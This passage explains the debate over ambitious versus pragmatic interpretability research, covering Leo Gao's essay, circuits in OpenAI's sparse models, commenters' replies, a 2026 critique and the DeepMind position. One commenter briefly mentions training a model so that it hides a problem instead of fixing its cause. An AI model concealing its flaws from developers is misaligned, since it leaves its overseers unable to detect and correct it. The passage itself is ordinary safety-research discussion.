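*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao's defence of full understanding, appeared at about the same time. Gao compares simpler methods to finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time, and mechanistic explanation to using a debugger, which can show a programmer several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's, and thinks researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

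As evidence of progress, Gao compares the circuits in OpenAI's sparse models with a well-known circuit from 2022. The 2022 circuit included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't explain any neurons. The sparse models' circuits perform tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that this isn't an equal comparison, because the team trained new models to be readable. The next goal is a readable model about as capable as GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, from 2018.

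One commenter replied that answering even one question about a model perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could make the answer wrong. The commenter allowed that strong but imperfect evidence might be enough, but in that case saw little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one. Another commenter thought the difference would appear when developers acted on their findings, because a deeper understanding could help them fix the cause of a problem rather than train the model to hide it.

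*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticizes DeepMind's approach for a different reason. It argues that interpretability takes extra work, so if it always has to beat simple outside methods on today's tasks, only the research that does so will survive, whether or not it improves understanding. This risk is real, but there is also an opposite risk, since researchers working on sparse autoencoders spent a long time improving a measure they hadn't shown to be useful.

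The disagreement is mainly about how to spend the time before much more capable AI arrives. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible, and the DeepMind team accepts that it might be achievable with more time and investment. Nanda also makes an exception for a future in which huge numbers of AI systems do the research, because that would be so unprecedented that nobody can predict the results with much confidence.
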